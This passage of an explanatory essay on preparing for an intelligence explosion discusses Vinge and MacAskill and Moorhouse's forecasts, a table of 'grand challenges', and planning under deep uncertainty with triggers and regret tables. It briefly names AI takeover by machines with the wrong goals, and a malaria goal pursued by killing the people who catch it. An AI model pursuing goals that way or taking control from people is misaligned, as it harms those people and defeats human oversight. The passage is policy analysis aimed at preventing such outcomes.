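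However, these forecasts depend on knowing the goal, and today's developers can't simply read a model's goals off its code. Knowing the goal may not be enough either, because the method also matters to the people affected. The rules of chess limit a program to legal moves, but a machine with the goal of eliminating malaria could do so by killing the people who catch it. And if several superintelligences of similar ability have different goals, the result is as hard to predict as a match between two copies of Deep Blue.

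### Vinge's search for the right nudge

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity, but he pointed out that people are "the initiators" and can set its initial conditions. He suggested that researchers could help by working on intelligence amplification, which means making people more capable by connecting them more closely with computers, instead of building separate machine minds. His proposals included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, building tools that combine an artist's taste with computer graphics, and eventually linking computers directly to the brain.

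Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change themselves. By the end of the essay, he was sure only that such projects deserved consideration and might give people more options. A reviewer had warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

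Vinge couldn't tell whether his own proposal would help or harm, even in the period before superhuman minds arrive. That doubt is harder to answer than our inability to foresee what happens after they arrive. A planner therefore needs measures that are unlikely to backfire, or that people can reverse if they do.

### A century of progress in ten years

The most detailed plan for preparing is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, two researchers at Forethought. They argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down.

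They compare the growth of human research effort, about 4 percent a year, with that of AI research effort, which they estimate was growing about 25-fold a year. AI's effort was growing this fast because each year models became 10 times as efficient to run and companies ran them on 2.5 times as much computing power. Even in their cautious case, AI's effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches that of human researchers, or about 10 million-fold in total. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the growth in their cautious case is still 1,000 times larger.

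The apparently enormous margin depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a million more researchers can't finish it in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that machines could plan much better experiments and that fields such as mathematics and computer science could provide much of the progress. But a century of progress in mathematics alone would not produce most of the dangers they want people to prepare for. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is also far less than a tenfold acceleration across all technology.

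"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of speed with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide. Technology could speed up tenfold while people still thought at the same speed and elected officials served terms of the same length.

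MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" for developments that could greatly change how well the future goes. They discuss these:

| Challenge | An example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Machines with the wrong goals take control from people |
| Destructive technology | Someone builds engineered diseases or swarms of insect-sized drones |
| Concentration of power | A ruler with an automated army no longer needs anyone's support |
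| Lock-in of values | A regime relies on AI officials whose loyalty never changes |
| Digital minds | Companies create huge numbers of AI systems that may be conscious and have no rights |
| Space | The first country to exploit the solar system outgrows all the others |
| Competition | The countries that take the most risks grow fastest |
| Public reasoning | Machines persuade people of falsehoods, or people stop listening to good arguments |
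| Abundance | Enormous new wealth goes to very few people |
| Unknown unknowns | A discovery changes how people understand the other problems |

In the last row, MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with Vinge. They accept that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main problems.

### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Some people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment needs work now. If the machine has the wrong goals, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it has the right ones, it can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, makes less sense if AI will soon search far more quickly. But they would start early if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

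1. **Will the problem arrive before AI can help to solve it?** Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to ask for help.
2. **Will a chance to deal with it disappear first?** Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in office when an explosion begins may stay there until it is over.
3. **Could work done now bring AI's help sooner, or to more people?** Officials who handle sensitive information often can't use the best models, and changing the rules takes time.

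The test works well on the problem of who gets the resources of space. The answer to the first question is probably no, because large industries in space would probably come only after robots had built many more factories on Earth, so AI could help before the problem became serious.

The answer to the second question is yes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost 60 years with little change. Countries may also be more willing to share while they don't know who will win. Suppose two rivals value any share of space resources at its square root, so that the first half is worth more to them than the second. An even split is worth 0.71 to each, while a 50 percent chance of getting everything is worth only 0.5, so both prefer to share. But once one of them is more than 71 percent sure of winning,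 it does better to race. The chance of an agreement can therefore disappear long before anyone has won.

The third question suggests that such an agreement could include a promise by countries not to send probes to settle other star systems for now. This would leave time for AI to help people decide how to govern those systems. Countries would have to make the promise early, but they could work out detailed rules for dividing up distant stars later.

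This assumes that countries would keep their promises after one had pulled far ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they think AI might eventually help enforce them.

Most of their other recommendations are meant to improve decisions in general, which would help even with problems nobody has foreseen. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments to train officials to use them. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do in unusual cases, such as when a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. They suggest that AI researchers form a union that could refuse to work for reckless companies. The researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

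### Planning when nobody agrees on the odds

Planners ordinarily multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. An insurer can do this for house fires because it has records of millions of houses. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. The singularity is such a case, because well-informed people disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

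One approach is to look for measures that work fairly well in many different futures. In a post to the discussion between Finney and colleagues, Vinge divided the possibilities "for planning purposes" into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity. He considered a very hard takeoff most likely and no singularity second most likely, because people would never learn to manage such complex software. A plan that suited only a very hard takeoff would have failed in the second case.

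The table compares three policies using invented scores for how well each would turn out. Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score in the same future.

| Policy | No explosion | Slow explosion | Fast explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Ban advanced AI now | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Require reports and agree on triggers | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

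Requiring reports and agreeing on triggers is the best option only if the explosion is slow, but it never scores far below the best, so a cautious planner might choose it without estimating any probabilities. The planner must still judge how much each outcome matters. If a ban scored 50 in a fast explosion because it would save humanity, its largest regret would still be 7, while the regret for relying on reports and triggers would rise to 48. People who want a ban and people who want only reporting may therefore agree about how uncertain the future is but disagree about how much is at stake.

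A trigger is an event after which people have agreed to do something specific. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that an intelligence explosion has begun when, for example, AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without such a trigger, each step might seem too small to justify a response. They also propose "if... then" agreements, such as rules for space that apply only after an explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Sceptics give up fairly little by signing these agreements, because if they are right the rules will never apply.

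A trigger is only useful if someone can measure it. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August 2026, for example, counts research that Claude led under human supervision, which is different from replacing the supervisors. The response also has to be ready in time. If the automated share rises by 4 percentage points a month, it goes from 26 to 50 percent in six months. A law that takes 18 months to pass would be ready by then only if the government had started it a year before the share reached 26 percent.

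Early signs could give some warning before a trigger. Vinge thought comparing scenarios could show which "symptoms to watch for". In his scenario without a singularity, software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so if a thousandfold increase in power brings a certain gain, the next equal gain takes another thousandfold increase. He expected engineers in that world to keep writing software whose behaviour they could fully specify. If the most powerful systems became unpredictable and easier to describe in biological terms, he would expect a singularity.

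Today's neural networks fit the second description rather well, since companies train them instead of writing their behaviour line by line. But the first description fits Thorstad's evidence that performance in several fields improves only steadily while computing power grows exponentially, so two signs that should have pointed to different futures have both appeared.

So a good sign has to be much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an explosion. A sign that appears 90 percent of the time before an explosion and 60 percent of the time without one should raise their estimate to only 60 percent. If the sign appeared just 10 percent of the time without one, their estimate should rise to 90 percent. Companies already have much of the relevant data, and the researchers who proposed new government powers in September 2026 want them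 to report it.

### What if there is much less time?

A century of progress may take less than the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. If it took one year, the equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis would last about three hours at that pace, and Kennedy would have two minutes to decide. No parliament could debate a response in time, and a trigger would be useful only if officials already had the power to act on it. Smith's objection that pacing would only postpone the explosion raises a similar worry that people could do little once it had begun.

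The best reply is that a faster explosion makes early preparation more important. Treaties already in force and officials who already understand AI would still help when there was no time to negotiate or learn. New weapons and space industries would also need factories, which would take longer to build than new software. But plans that depend on public debate during a software explosion would fail.

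MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the explosion earlier so that it spreads over a longer period. If developers find more software improvements now, fewer will remain for machines to find all at once. But the benefit seems too small to justify bringing the danger closer. Forethought's own rough estimates leave room for about 40 doublings of software efficiency, and an extra year of progress at the threefold annual improvement the paper assumes would use up only about 1.6 of them.

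### Does it take attention from present harms?

Critics object that planning for an uncertain intelligence explosion takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Criminals already use AI to clone voices for fraud, and governments have used unfair software to judge welfare claims. The critics have a point, because few officials understand the technology and those who do have limited time.

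Some preparations help with both an intelligence explosion and the ordinary problems of AI. An auditor who can inspect a company's models may find bias as well as dangerous abilities, and a system for reporting accidents is useful whether the accidents are small or large. Officials who understand AI well enough to respond to an explosion will also be better at regulating ordinary AI products.

Other preparations compete with present needs. Rules for mining asteroids would not help someone who had wrongly lost a benefit payment. For technologies that would probably arrive late, MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly want a few people to develop expertise. A ministry with ten AI specialists could reasonably assign one to space law, but would struggle to justify assigning five.
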